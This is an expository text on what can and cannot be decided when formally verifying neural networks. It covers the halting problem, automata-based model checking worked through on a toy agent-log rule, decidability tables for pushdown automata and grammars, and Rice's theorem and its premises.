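# Limits of formal verification for neural network behaviour: what can and cannot be decided

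## Decision problems, networks and behavioural properties

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs someone tries. Engineers have long used formal verification on circuits, protocols and conventional programs. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to neural networks, which are functions whose numerical parameters (the weights) are set by training rather than by a programmer.

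A tiny network is enough to show the difference between testing and proof. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), describe a network with two inputs, three intermediate units and one output that computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights. The new network is close to correct on three inputs, sending (3, 2) to 3.049, (4, 9) to 9.026 and (4, 93) to 92.79, but it sends (100, 0) to 107.9. The first three inputs are reasonable tests and miss this failure, but anyone trying to prove that the output always stays within 1 of the larger input would have found it.

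How far such checks can be automated depends on the kind of network, the arithmetic and the property being checked. Computability theory provides the terms for describing this dependence precisely.

### Decision problems and the halting problem

A decision problem is a collection, usually infinite, of yes/no questions of the same form. For example, "Is *n* prime?" is a decision problem, and the question for each number *n* is one instance. An algorithm decides the problem if it halts on every instance with the right answer. The problem is decidable if such an algorithm exists, and undecidable otherwise.

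Only a problem that covers infinitely many questions can be undecidable. Any finite list of questions is trivially decidable, because there is a program that prints the correct answers from a table, even if nobody yet knows which table is correct.

Some problems are only semidecidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program confirms every case where it stops, but a program that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains that a problem is fully decidable if one algorithm can confirm its yes-instances and another can confirm its no-instances. Running both side by side decides the problem, because one of them must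 eventually finish.

No algorithm decides the halting problem. The usual proof is by contradiction. If a program H always halted and correctly reported whether a given program halts on a given input, we could build a program *q* that takes a program *p* as input and uses H to find out whether *p* halts when run on its own text. We would make *q* loop forever if *p* halts and stop if *p* does not. When run on its own text, *q* would then halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

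Textbooks usually credit this argument to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor the argument appears there. Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove other problems undecidable, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to the halting problem and closer to the concerns of anyone verifying a system, who needs to know whether it will ever produce a particular output.

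A reduction from problem A to problem B translates each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If A is undecidable and reduces to B, then B is undecidable too, since an algorithm for B would yield one for A. Most undecidability proofs for neural networks work this way, by showing how to build, for each program or automaton, a network that imitates it.

### Three kinds of network

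A feedforward network maps a vector of fixed length to another vector of fixed length. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes $f(Ax + b)$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $A$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector and $f$ is a non-linear function. In a ReLU network, $f$ applies max(0, *x*) to each number, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer may leave its numbers unchanged. Bollig's exact network relies on the identity max(*x*₁, *x*₂) = max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + *x*₂. To classify images, a feedforward network produces one score per label, and the user takes the label with the highest score. A feedforward network always finishes after the same number of steps.

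A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that serves as its memory. At each step it combines the old state with the new item to get the next state, using the same weights every time. It can read text if each letter of a finite alphabet is assigned a vector, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) for a two-letter alphabet. The network is then a function on strings of any length. If it outputs a single number at the end and the user accepts every string that scores above some threshold, as with a spam filter, the network recognises a set of strings, which theorists call its language.

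A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also works on sequences but has no such running state. Its central operation is attention, which compares each position in the string with the others, turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. These two steps repeat for a fixed number of layers.

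A transformer can act as a recogniser, giving one answer per string, or it can generate text by appending one symbol at a time until it produces a special end-of-sequence symbol. In Bollig's definition, the output is undefined if that symbol never appears. A generating transformer can therefore fail to halt, while a recogniser with a fixed number of layers always halts. This difference matters for any claim about "transformers" in general.

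These definitions use exact numbers. Bollig's weights are fractions of any size, and the inputs to his feedforward networks are real numbers. A network on a physical chip rounds every value to a limited number of bits, which can change whether a problem is decidable.

### The verification problem

A specification has two halves. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes it as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on inputs and Ψ a condition on outputs. The verification problem for a network *N* is then the question whether

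$$\text{for every } x:\quad \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(N(x)).$$

For the faulty maximum network, Φ might restrict both inputs to the range from 0 to 100, and Ψ might require an output within 1 of the larger input. Ψ then depends on the inputs as well as the output, which can be handled by having the network copy its inputs to its outputs. The network fails this specification, with (100, 0) as a counterexample. The best-studied specification is local robustness, where Φ restricts the input to images within a small distance of a given image, and Ψ requires the original label to score higher than every other label.

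*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reverses the question by describing the *unsafe* outputs and looking for an allowed input that leads to one. This is the reachability problem, and the network is verified if no such input exists. When the network reads strings and a computer can work out its output on each string exactly, violations are at least semidecidable, because a program can check all strings in order of length and stop at the first allowed string with an unsafe output. If there is no such string, the search never ends, so a proof of correctness has to come from another method.

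Some sensible requirements compare two runs, so they don't fit the one-input template. Bollig's examples include fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision, and equivalence, which requires that a small network give the same classifications as a large one. This is not a major obstacle for feedforward networks, because two of them can be placed side by side and treated as a single larger network.

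Writing the specification is a harder problem. Nobody can state mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. A proof covers only the property in the formula, which may be much less than what its users care about.

### Behavioural properties

A property is behavioural if it depends only on the input-output function a system computes. Robustness and fairness are behavioural. If two networks compute the same function, either both have a given behavioural property or neither does.

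Many properties fail this test, including "the network has at most ten layers" and "no weight exceeds 10". In Bollig's exact network, one unit computes max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0). If its incoming weights are multiplied by 20 and its outgoing weight is divided by 20, the network still computes the same function, but it now has a weight of 20 and no longer satisfies the second property.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of property can differ enormously in how hard they are to decide. Whether any weight exceeds 10 can be checked in a single pass over the weights in any architecture, including those that can simulate arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to nearly every question about what programs compute, applies only to behavioural properties.

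### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network meets the specification. It is sound if it never certifies a network that violates the specification, and complete if it certifies every network that meets it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes failures of soundness as missed violations and failures of completeness as false alarms. A sound verifier therefore misses no violations but may produce false alarms.

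Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Some papers define completeness more strictly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), for example, requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A sound verifier that meets this stricter definition is an algorithm that decides the problem.

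If verification is undecidable for some class of networks, no verifier for that class can be sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate. Suppose the networks take strings as input and a sound verifier eventually certifies every correct one. Running it alongside an exhaustive search for a counterexample would then decide the problem, because one of the two would always finish. A sound verifier for such a class of string networks must therefore leave some correct networks uncertified, even if it is allowed to run forever.

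*SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that implementation bugs can make a verifier unsound even when the underlying mathematics is sound. A counterexample exposes a false certificate, but if no tool finds one, the error can go unnoticed.

### One class, one network, and the cost

People who argue about whether neural networks "can be verified" are often talking about three separate matters.

A problem is decidable for a class of networks if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every network in the class. An undecidability theorem shows only that no such algorithm exists.

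An undecidability theorem leaves open, in nearly every particular case, whether someone can prove a given network correct. The best evidence comes from the halting problem itself. No general algorithm solves it, yet *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, the bbchallenge Collaboration and colleagues, 2025) determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines halts when started on a blank tape. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. An earlier paper, *Turing machines deciders, part I* (the bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025), describes programs that return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, each specialised in one pattern of endless running. A sound but incomplete verifier for networks has the same design.

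There is also a subtler limit on single cases. If a proof system proves no falsehoods and a computer can check its proofs, there are machines that run forever for which the system has no proof that they do. Otherwise, running a machine while searching through all proofs would decide the halting problem. A different or stronger system may cover any particular machine that the first one misses, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a given machine or network used in practice is one of those missed.

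The last matter is what the answer costs. Complexity theory measures this by how the time or memory of the best algorithm grows with the size of the instance, in the worst case. The baseline is P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. Above it, in order of cost, come these:

| Class | What puts a problem in it |
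|---|---|
| NP | Every yes-instance has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves it with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| NEXP | Every yes-instance has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | An algorithm solves it with exponential memory |

Each class contains the ones above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains which of these containments are known to be strict. For example, NEXP is strictly larger than NP. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

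Deciding whether a violation exists is often in NP, because a counterexample can serve as the certificate, which we check by running the network on that input and inspecting the output. Deciding whether there is no violation is then in coNP, the class of problems whose no-instances have short certificates.

All of these problems, including the EXPSPACE-complete ones, are decidable. The standard NP-complete problem is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, too many for any computer to try, but the list is finite and a procedure could in principle check each one. Good solvers often handle far larger formulas because typical cases are easier than the worst case. An undecidable problem has no such finite list to check, and no limit on time or memory that can be calculated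 from the size of the instance is enough for every case.

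## What can be decided about finite automata and context-free grammars

A finite automaton, like a network that reads text, has infinitely many possible inputs. An algorithm can still always determine whether the automaton meets a specification, if the specification can also be written as a finite automaton. Many decidability proofs for neural networks translate the network into a form that this algorithm, or a similar one, can handle.

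A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible moves, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state.

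### The automata method

Suppose a software agent writes a log using three kinds of token: c when a user confirms an action, d when the agent deletes a file, and o for everything else. The rule is that no d may appear before the first c, so a log with no c must have no d. The developer wants to know whether every log the agent can produce follows the rule.

Let A be an automaton that accepts the agent's possible logs and B one that accepts the logs that follow the rule. The question is then whether L(A), the language of A, lies inside L(B). The classical solution, as *Antichains for the Automata-Based Approach to Model-Checking* (2009) describes it, is to look for a string that A accepts and B does not:

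$$L(A) \subseteq L(B) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad L(A) \cap \overline{L(B)} = \varnothing,$$

where the bar stands for the complement, the set of all strings outside L(B).

The first step is to model the system. Suppose the agent has two states, *idle* and *authorised*. When idle, it can log o and stay idle, or log c and become authorised. When authorised, it can log o and stay authorised, or log d and return to idle. The log may end at any point, so both states are accepting.

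The next step is to complement the specification. An automaton for the rule needs three states, which we can call *waiting*, *permitted* and *violated*. It starts in waiting, stays there on o, moves to permitted on c and moves to violated on d. It never leaves permitted or violated. Its accepting states are waiting and permitted. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states gives an automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden logs, which are those that take the automaton to violated.

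The product automaton runs the agent and the forbidden-log automaton in parallel on the same log. Its 2 × 3 = 6 states are pairs, such as (idle, waiting). It accepts when both automata accept, which here means in any pair that contains violated.

The last step is to test whether the product accepts anything, by searching the graph of pairs from the start. From (idle, waiting), o leads back to the same pair and c leads to (authorised, permitted). From there, d leads to (idle, permitted). The search finds no other pairs. None of these three pairs contains violated, so no log of any length breaks the rule.

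Giving the agent a third state, *resuming*, for interrupted jobs introduces a bug. When idle, the agent can now log o and move to resuming, where it logs d and returns to idle. The search now goes from (idle, waiting) to (resuming, waiting) on o, and then to (idle, violated) on d. This path produces the log "od", a counterexample that the developer can replay.

A finite search covers infinitely many logs because any long enough path through the graph visits some pair twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter path to the same pair. The buggy agent's product has nine pairs, so if the agent has any forbidden log, it has one with at most eight tokens.

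### What the method costs

The search takes time proportional to the size of the product graph, which can be enormous when the system has many parts. Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combined states. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes ways to check such a system without storing the full product graph. The memory needed grows with the square of the sum of the logarithms of the component sizes, which is on the order of 10,000 bits in this example, but using less memory doesn't guarantee a fast answer.

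Complementing the specification can also take a lot of computation. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states works only for deterministic automata. A nondeterministic automaton rejects a string only if all its runs reject it, so, as *Unifying Büchi Complementation Constructions* (2013) explains, the complement has to take every run into account. The usual method builds a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the original states, which can turn *n* states into 2ⁿ. The system never needs complementing, so the buggy agent's nondeterminism (o can leave it idle or send it to resuming) causes no trouble.

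Some requirements concern logs that never end, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". For these the method uses Büchi automata, which read infinite strings and accept a string if they pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The method carries over because, as Bollig notes, the union, intersection or complement of Büchi automata is always another Büchi automaton, and testing one for emptiness takes linear time. Complementation is again the slow step. Büchi's original construction is doubly exponential, and *Antichains for the Automata-Based Approach to Model-Checking* reports that tools such as SPIN avoid it by having the user supply the complement or by accepting only specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL).

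LTL describes sequences with operators such as "until" and "since". It can express the log rule that every d has a c somewhere before it. Putting "not" in front of a formula complements it, but some short formulas need exponentially larger automata, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) recall in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. Using LTL to describe transformers brings the same trade-off between short descriptions and hard decision problems.

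### When the system needs a stack

The two-state agent can hold only one unused confirmation. Suppose instead that users can give several confirmations in advance, and each d uses up one earlier c. Then the log "ccdd" is possible but "cdd" is not.

No finite automaton accepts exactly these logs. An automaton with *k* states must be in the same state after *i* confirmations as after *j*, for some *i* < *j* ≤ *k*. It therefore accepts both or rejects both of two logs, *i* c's followed by *j* d's and *j* c's followed by *j* d's, although only the second is possible.

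A context-free grammar can generate them. It works by rewriting a start symbol S until only tokens remain, using these rules:

$$S \to \varepsilon \qquad S \to oS \qquad S \to cS \qquad S \to cSdS$$

Here ε is the empty string. The rule S → cS adds a confirmation that may go unused, and S → cSdS pairs a confirmation with a later deletion. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can describe the same language. It pushes a symbol when it reads c, pops one when it reads d, and rejects if it reads d when the stack is empty.

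Does this agent still obey the rule that no d comes before the first c? It does, and an algorithm can establish this by combining the grammar with the forbidden-log automaton. Write W, P and V for waiting, permitted and violated. For every pair of states *p* and *q*, introduce a new symbol $S_{pq}$ that generates those strings from S which take the automaton from *p* to *q*. The rule S → cSdS becomes a family of rules

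$$S_{pq} \to c\,S_{p'r}\,d\,S_{r'q},$$

one for each choice of *p*, *q* and *r*, where *p′* is the state that c leads to from *p*, and *r′* is the state that d leads to from *r*. The other rules change in the same way. The symbol $S_{WV}$ now generates exactly the forbidden logs that the agent can produce.

It remains to find out whether $S_{WV}$ generates anything. A symbol is productive if some rule rewrites it into tokens and symbols already known to be productive. The algorithm marks productive symbols in rounds:

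- The rule S → ε makes $S_{WW}$, $S_{PP}$ and $S_{VV}$ productive straight away.
- The rule $S_{WP} \to c\,S_{PP}$ then adds $S_{WP}$.
- The next round adds nothing, so the marking stops with four of the nine symbols productive.

$S_{WV}$ is not among them, so the agent follows the rule. Adding the rule S → odS, which is a version of the earlier bug, would make $S_{WV}$ productive in the second round through $S_{WV} \to od\,S_{VV}$.

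This works for any grammar and any finite automaton, because the marking takes at most as many rounds as there are symbols. It also takes only polynomial time. *Pushdown Model Checking Above the Cubic Bottleneck* (2026) equates the problem with what program analysts call CFL reachability. Alur and Madhusudan (2005), in *Visibly Pushdown Languages*, give a bound of *n*³ steps for testing emptiness, where *n* is the number of states of the pushdown automaton. A dramatically faster method is unlikely. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) proves that, on that standard model of a computer, no algorithm can solve the problem in time *N* raised to any power below 2, where *N* is the input size. Swernofsky and Wehar had earlier shown that when the product includes several finite automata, the exponent must grow in proportion to their number.

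Software verifiers use this procedure on real programs. To check a C program, for example, a verifier replaces it with a simplified model, a pushdown automaton whose stack tracks unfinished procedure calls. It then turns the negated specification into a finite automaton and tests whether the two languages overlap. If the model allows everything the program can do and more, finding no overlap shows that the program meets the specification, but a counterexample may be a false alarm.

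### Why the reverse question is undecidable

The check above determines whether everything the grammar generates satisfies a regular rule. The reverse inclusion holds when the grammar generates everything the rule allows. A developer might check this to find out whether an agent is too restricted, or because the grammar is the specification and a finite automaton is the system.

No algorithm answers this for all grammars, even in the simplest case, universality, where the question is whether a grammar generates every string over its alphabet. The proof converts each Turing machine and input into a grammar that generates every string if and only if the machine never halts on that input.

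A snapshot of a Turing machine records its tape, its state and the position of its head, and can be written as a string. A halting computation is then a list of snapshots $C_1, C_2, C_3, \ldots$ that begins with the correct starting position and ends with the machine halted. Write the list with separators and with every second snapshot backwards:

$$C_1 \,\#\, C_2^{R} \,\#\, C_3 \,\#\, C_4^{R} \,\#\, \cdots$$

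This string is a computation history. Every string that is not a valid halting history of the given machine on the given input has at least one error. It may be badly formed, start in the wrong position, end before the machine halts, or contain a snapshot that doesn't follow from the one before it.

A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can accept exactly these strings, because if a string contains an error, at least one run checks the place where it occurs. A finite automaton can detect every error except a wrong step. To detect a wrong step, the pushdown automaton pushes one snapshot onto its stack and pops it while reading the next. Every second snapshot is written backwards, so the symbols come off the stack in the right order for comparison. A valid step changes the snapshot only around the machine's head, so the automaton can check whether the change follows the machine's rules.

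The automaton rejects the machine's valid halting histories and accepts every other string, so it accepts every string exactly when the machine never halts. A program can construct this automaton and convert it to a grammar, so an algorithm that decides whether a grammar generates every string would solve the halting problem.

Equivalence, the problem of whether two context-free grammars generate the same language, is also undecidable, because universality is the special case in which one grammar generates every string. Inclusion, the problem of whether one grammar's language contains the other's, is undecidable too. Difference is still semidecidable. A program can decide whether a grammar generates a given string, so it can test strings one by one until it finds one that only one of the grammars generates.

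The same histories show why no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a context-free system meets a context-free specification. One pushdown automaton can check every step from an odd-numbered snapshot to the next, and another can check every step from an even-numbered one. A single stack can't make both checks, because comparing a snapshot removes it from the stack, and the next comparison needs it again. The strings that pass both checks, with the right beginning and end, are the valid halting histories. An algorithm that could tell whether two context-free languages share a string would therefore solve the halting problem.

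### Deterministic pushdown automata

A deterministic pushdown automaton never has a choice of moves. Deterministic pushdown languages are closed under complement, so universality can be decided by testing whether the complement is empty. But they are not closed under intersection, and inclusion remains undecidable because the two automata that check odd and even steps can both be deterministic, and their languages overlap exactly when one is not contained in the complement of the other.

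Equivalence took much longer to settle. According to ACM SIGACT's *2002 Gödel Prize* citation, Ginsburg and Greibach posed the question in 1966, and Géraud Sénizergues won the prize for proving it decidable. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar, 2018) gives a simpler proof of a more general theorem. It compares two machines using a game in which each machine's moves must match the other's. Jančar's algorithm first calculates how many rounds are enough to reveal any difference, so it can stop after searching that many.

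That bound may be extremely large. For deterministic pushdown automata, the best upper bound that Jančar cites puts equivalence in TOWER, a class in which the running time can be a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input. The known lower bound is only P-hardness. Henry and Sénizergues describe a working program for the problem in *LALBLC a program testing the equivalence of dpda's*, and they too say the problem's complexity is far from understood. *Bisimulation Equivalence of First-Order Grammars is ACKERMANN-Complete* (2019) shows that the time needed for a more general problem eventually outgrows even these towers. The confirmation log needs only a counter, because its stack holds only one kind of symbol. For deterministic automata with one counter, equivalence is NL-complete, as *Equivalence of Deterministic Weighted Real-time One-Counter Automata* (2024) notes.

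NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve using working memory logarithmic in the input size, and L is its deterministic counterpart. Both lie inside P. Where the table gives only a class name, the problem is complete for that class. Membership is the problem of deciding whether the recogniser accepts a given string, with both supplied as input. The table follows Okhotin and Salomaa's *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata* (2014) and Alur and Madhusudan, with Jančar's bounds for deterministic pushdown equivalence.

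| | Membership | Emptiness | Universality | Inclusion | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automata | L | NL | NL | NL | NL |
| Nondeterministic finite automata | NL | NL | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Deterministic pushdown automata | P | P | Decidable | Undecidable | Decidable: P-hard, in TOWER |
| Context-free grammars | P | P | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
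| Turing machines | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

It is easy to decide whether a context-free grammar generates at least one string, but no algorithm can decide, for every such grammar, whether it generates all strings over its alphabet.

### Visibly pushdown languages

Many questions that are undecidable for context-free grammars become decidable if the input determines when the automaton pushes and pops. Alur and Madhusudan divide the alphabet into calls, returns and local symbols. A visibly pushdown automaton must push on a call, pop on a return and leave the stack unchanged on a local symbol. Kurt Mehlhorn had studied the same machines in 1980 under the name "input-driven".

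The confirmation log fits this pattern, with c as a call, d as a return and o as a local symbol. Some context-free languages do not, such as the set of strings with equally many c's and d's in any order. No division of the alphabet makes that language visibly pushdown, because the same symbol would sometimes have to push and sometimes pop.

Two visibly pushdown automata that divide the alphabet in the same way push and pop at the same moments, so their stacks always have the same height. A single stack of paired symbols can replace both, and the product construction works again. Two ordinary pushdown automata can't share a stack like this, since one may push while the other pops.

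Visibly pushdown languages are also closed under complement, because every nondeterministic visibly pushdown automaton has a deterministic equivalent. For finite automata, tracking the set of states a run could be in was enough. Here the deterministic machine tracks pairs of states, recording where a run was just after the latest unmatched call and where it is now. When the matching return arrives, the machine uses these pairs to update the set it had stored on the stack. Okhotin and Salomaa give its size as $2^{n^2}$ states for an original with *n* states, and some languages need that many, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

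Inclusion, universality and equivalence are therefore decidable. They are complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which lies between PSPACE and NEXP. If the automata are deterministic, inclusion and equivalence take only polynomial time. Alur and Madhusudan point out that the running time is exponential only in the size of the specification, which is usually much smaller than the system.

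A visibly pushdown specification can require that a procedure run only while some other procedure is waiting for it to return, or that if one condition holds at a call, another holds at the matching return. No finite automaton can express the general form of these rules, since calls can nest to any depth. Dubrulle, Bruyère and colleagues (2026) note that visibly pushdown automata are also used to check XML and JSON documents against their schemas as the documents stream in.

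Alur and Madhusudan also prove that every context-free language becomes visibly pushdown if each symbol carries a tag recording whether the automaton pushed, popped or did neither. So a designer who controls the log format can sometimes make an undecidable check decidable by logging the stack operations, but only if the specification uses the same tags in the same way.

### Four conditions for the method

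Applied to any other kind of system, including a neural network, the automata method needs four things.

1. **An effective translation.** An algorithm must turn the system into an automaton or grammar of the chosen class. It's not enough that a suitable automaton exists. Take a program that ignores its input, runs some fixed computation, and accepts if the computation halts. Its language contains either every string or none, and a one-state automaton recognises it in both cases, but choosing the right automaton for every such program would mean solving the halting problem. An automaton learned from samples of a network's behaviour has a similar gap until someone proves that it matches the network.

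2. **Closure under the required operations.** It must be possible to complement the specification and to intersect the result with the system, and the intersection must belong to a class that the emptiness test can handle.

3. **A decidable emptiness test.** Graph search does this for finite automata, and marking productive symbols does it for grammars.

4. **A specification in a compatible class.** A regular specification works for a context-free system. A visibly pushdown specification works for a visibly pushdown system if both divide the alphabet in the same way. An arbitrary context-free specification fails even for a finite automaton, because the reverse question above is undecidable.

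Together these conditions are sufficient for a decision procedure, but questions about a system that fails one of them may still be decidable. For example, the languages of deterministic pushdown automata are not closed under intersection, but Sénizergues proved that equivalence of these automata is decidable. Showing that neural networks fail one of the conditions therefore does not prove that a question about them is undecidable, and that claim needs its own proof.

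## Rice's theorem and its premises

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's doctoral research at Syracuse University, shows that nearly every question about the behaviour of ordinary programs is undecidable, like the halting problem. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) considers programs that list sets of whole numbers. It proves that no algorithm can determine from such a program whether its set has a given property, unless all the sets that such programs can list have the property or none do.

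### The theorem and its proof

A program can run forever on some inputs, so it computes a partial function, which has no value at those inputs. Two programs compute the same partial function if they halt on the same inputs and give the same output on each of them.

Textbooks now usually state the theorem for these functions. Number the Turing machines 0, 1, 2, … and write $\varphi_e$ for the partial function that machine *e* computes. A property of machines is then a set *P* of numbers. It is behavioural if, for all *m* and *n*,

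$$\varphi_m = \varphi_n \;\Rightarrow\; (m \in P \Leftrightarrow n \in P),$$

and non-trivial if some machines belong to *P* and others do not. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial behavioural property is undecidable.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For example, suppose a verifier could determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs a log in which a deletion d comes before the first confirmation c. Given any machine M and input w, we write a program T that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and outputs the log "d" if that run ever stops. T outputs such a log if and only if M halts on w. The verifier needs only T's text, so it could solve the halting problem without anyone running T.

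The general proof replaces "output d" with whatever behaviour is in question. Let Loop be a program that never halts on any input, and suppose that Loop lacks the property *P*. Since *P* is non-trivial, some program B has it. Build T as follows:

1. On input *x*, run M on *w* and discard the result.
2. Then run B on *x* and return its output.

If M halts on *w*, then T computes the same function as B, so T has the property. If M runs forever on *w*, T never reaches the second step, so it computes the same function as Loop and lacks the property. An algorithm that decides *P* would therefore decide whether M halts on *w*. If Loop has the property instead, we choose a B that lacks it, and T then has the property exactly when M does not halt on *w*.

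Loop has the property for most safety requirements, since a program that never outputs anything breaks no rule about outputs. For these requirements, the proof shows more than undecidability. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, recall a stronger form of the theorem, in which either the halting problem or its complement reduces to *P*. Here the complement reduces to *P*, because T obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever. No algorithm can confirm every program that runs forever, so no algorithm can confirm every program that obeys the rule, even with unlimited time.

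Violations are often easier to confirm. Rice showed that the property "the set contains the number *k*" is semidecidable, since one can run the program and wait for *k* to appear. He conjectured that every semidecidable property can be confirmed from some finite part of the output. This is now part of the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

### Translating programs into another class

The theorem also holds for many other classes of programs and machines. Number the members of some class 0, 1, 2, … and let $\alpha_e$ be the partial function that member *e* computes. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the standard condition. The numbering α is acceptable if there are computable functions *f* and *g*, defined on all numbers, such that for every *e*

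$$\alpha_e = \varphi_{f(e)} \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_e = \alpha_{g(e)}.$$

*f* translates each member of the class into an equivalent Turing machine, and *g* translates each Turing machine into an equivalent member of the class. If the numbering is acceptable, every non-trivial behavioural property of the class is undecidable.

The translation *f* is easy to find for any class that a computer can simulate exactly. The translation *g* is harder. The proof builds T as a Turing machine, and *g* has to turn T into a member of the class before a decider for that class can take it as input. For neural networks, this means showing how to construct, from any program, a network that computes the same function.

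Finite automata have no such *g*. Whether an automaton accepts at least one string is a non-trivial behavioural property, yet graph search decides it. The proof of Rice's theorem fails for automata because T has to run an arbitrary machine M. M may use any amount of tape, and a fixed number of states cannot record everything on it.

A class of programs can have undecidable questions without being Turing-complete. Consider a class of programs that always halt. It has no acceptable numbering, because some Turing machines don't halt. Some non-trivial behavioural properties are decidable for this class. For example, we can find out whether a program outputs 5 on input 0 by running it. But whether a program outputs 1 on some input can be undecidable. Given a Turing machine M and an input *w*, we can write a program that, on input *n*, runs M on *w* for *n* steps and outputs 1 if M has halted by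 then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it outputs 1 on some input if and only if M halts on *w*.

Rice ended his paper by showing that his theorem about listed sets still holds if the listing programs always halt, and even if they compute only primitive recursive functions (roughly, those a programmer can write using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start). We can still check such a program's output on input 0, because the theorem concerns the whole set of outputs. A transformer used as a recogniser also always halts, but this alone does not make questions about all its inputs decidable.

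### Functions on a finite domain

A Boolean circuit has a fixed number *n* of binary inputs. An algorithm can try all $2^n$ combinations of input values, record the outputs in a table, and decide any property that it can check from that table. This is impractical when *n* is large. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, so there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images.

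Hemaspaandra and Rothe ask whether Rice's theorem has an analogue in computational complexity. They build on Borchert and Stephan's result about circuit properties that depend only on how many inputs the circuit accepts, such as "none" or "an even number". Deciding any non-trivial property of this kind is UP-hard, where UP is the class of NP problems whose yes-instances each have exactly one certificate. Hemaspaandra and Rothe prove hardness for a larger class, in which yes-instances may have up to some constant number of certificates.

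This is a much weaker limit than Rice's. Nobody has proved that problems in UP need more than polynomial time, and the result covers only properties that count accepted inputs. A single evaluation decides whether a circuit accepts the all-zero input, which is also a behavioural property.

### Limits on running time and size

A cap on running time is not a behavioural property, because a programmer can always slow a program down without changing what it computes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) proves this for caps on time, memory and any other resource that a program can waste in the same way. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to such caps.

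Some properties that aren't behavioural are easy to decide. We can check whether a machine has *n* states by counting them. Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the example of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which we can find out by running it for up to seven steps.

Other properties are undecidable, and a small change to a property can determine whether it is decidable. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, first considers whether a machine always stops within 5 steps. This is decidable because a machine can't read past the fifth symbol in 5 steps, so it is enough to test every input of length at most 5.

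The problem becomes undecidable for machines with several tapes if the limit is *n* + 1 steps on inputs of length *n*. Given a machine H, Gajser constructs a machine with several tapes that simulates H on a blank tape, using its own input to count the steps. On an input of length *n*, the new machine stops after *n* + 1 steps, but if H halts sooner, the new machine loops forever. It therefore keeps to the limit on every input if and only if H never halts, so an algorithm that could check this limit for all such machines would solve the halting problem.

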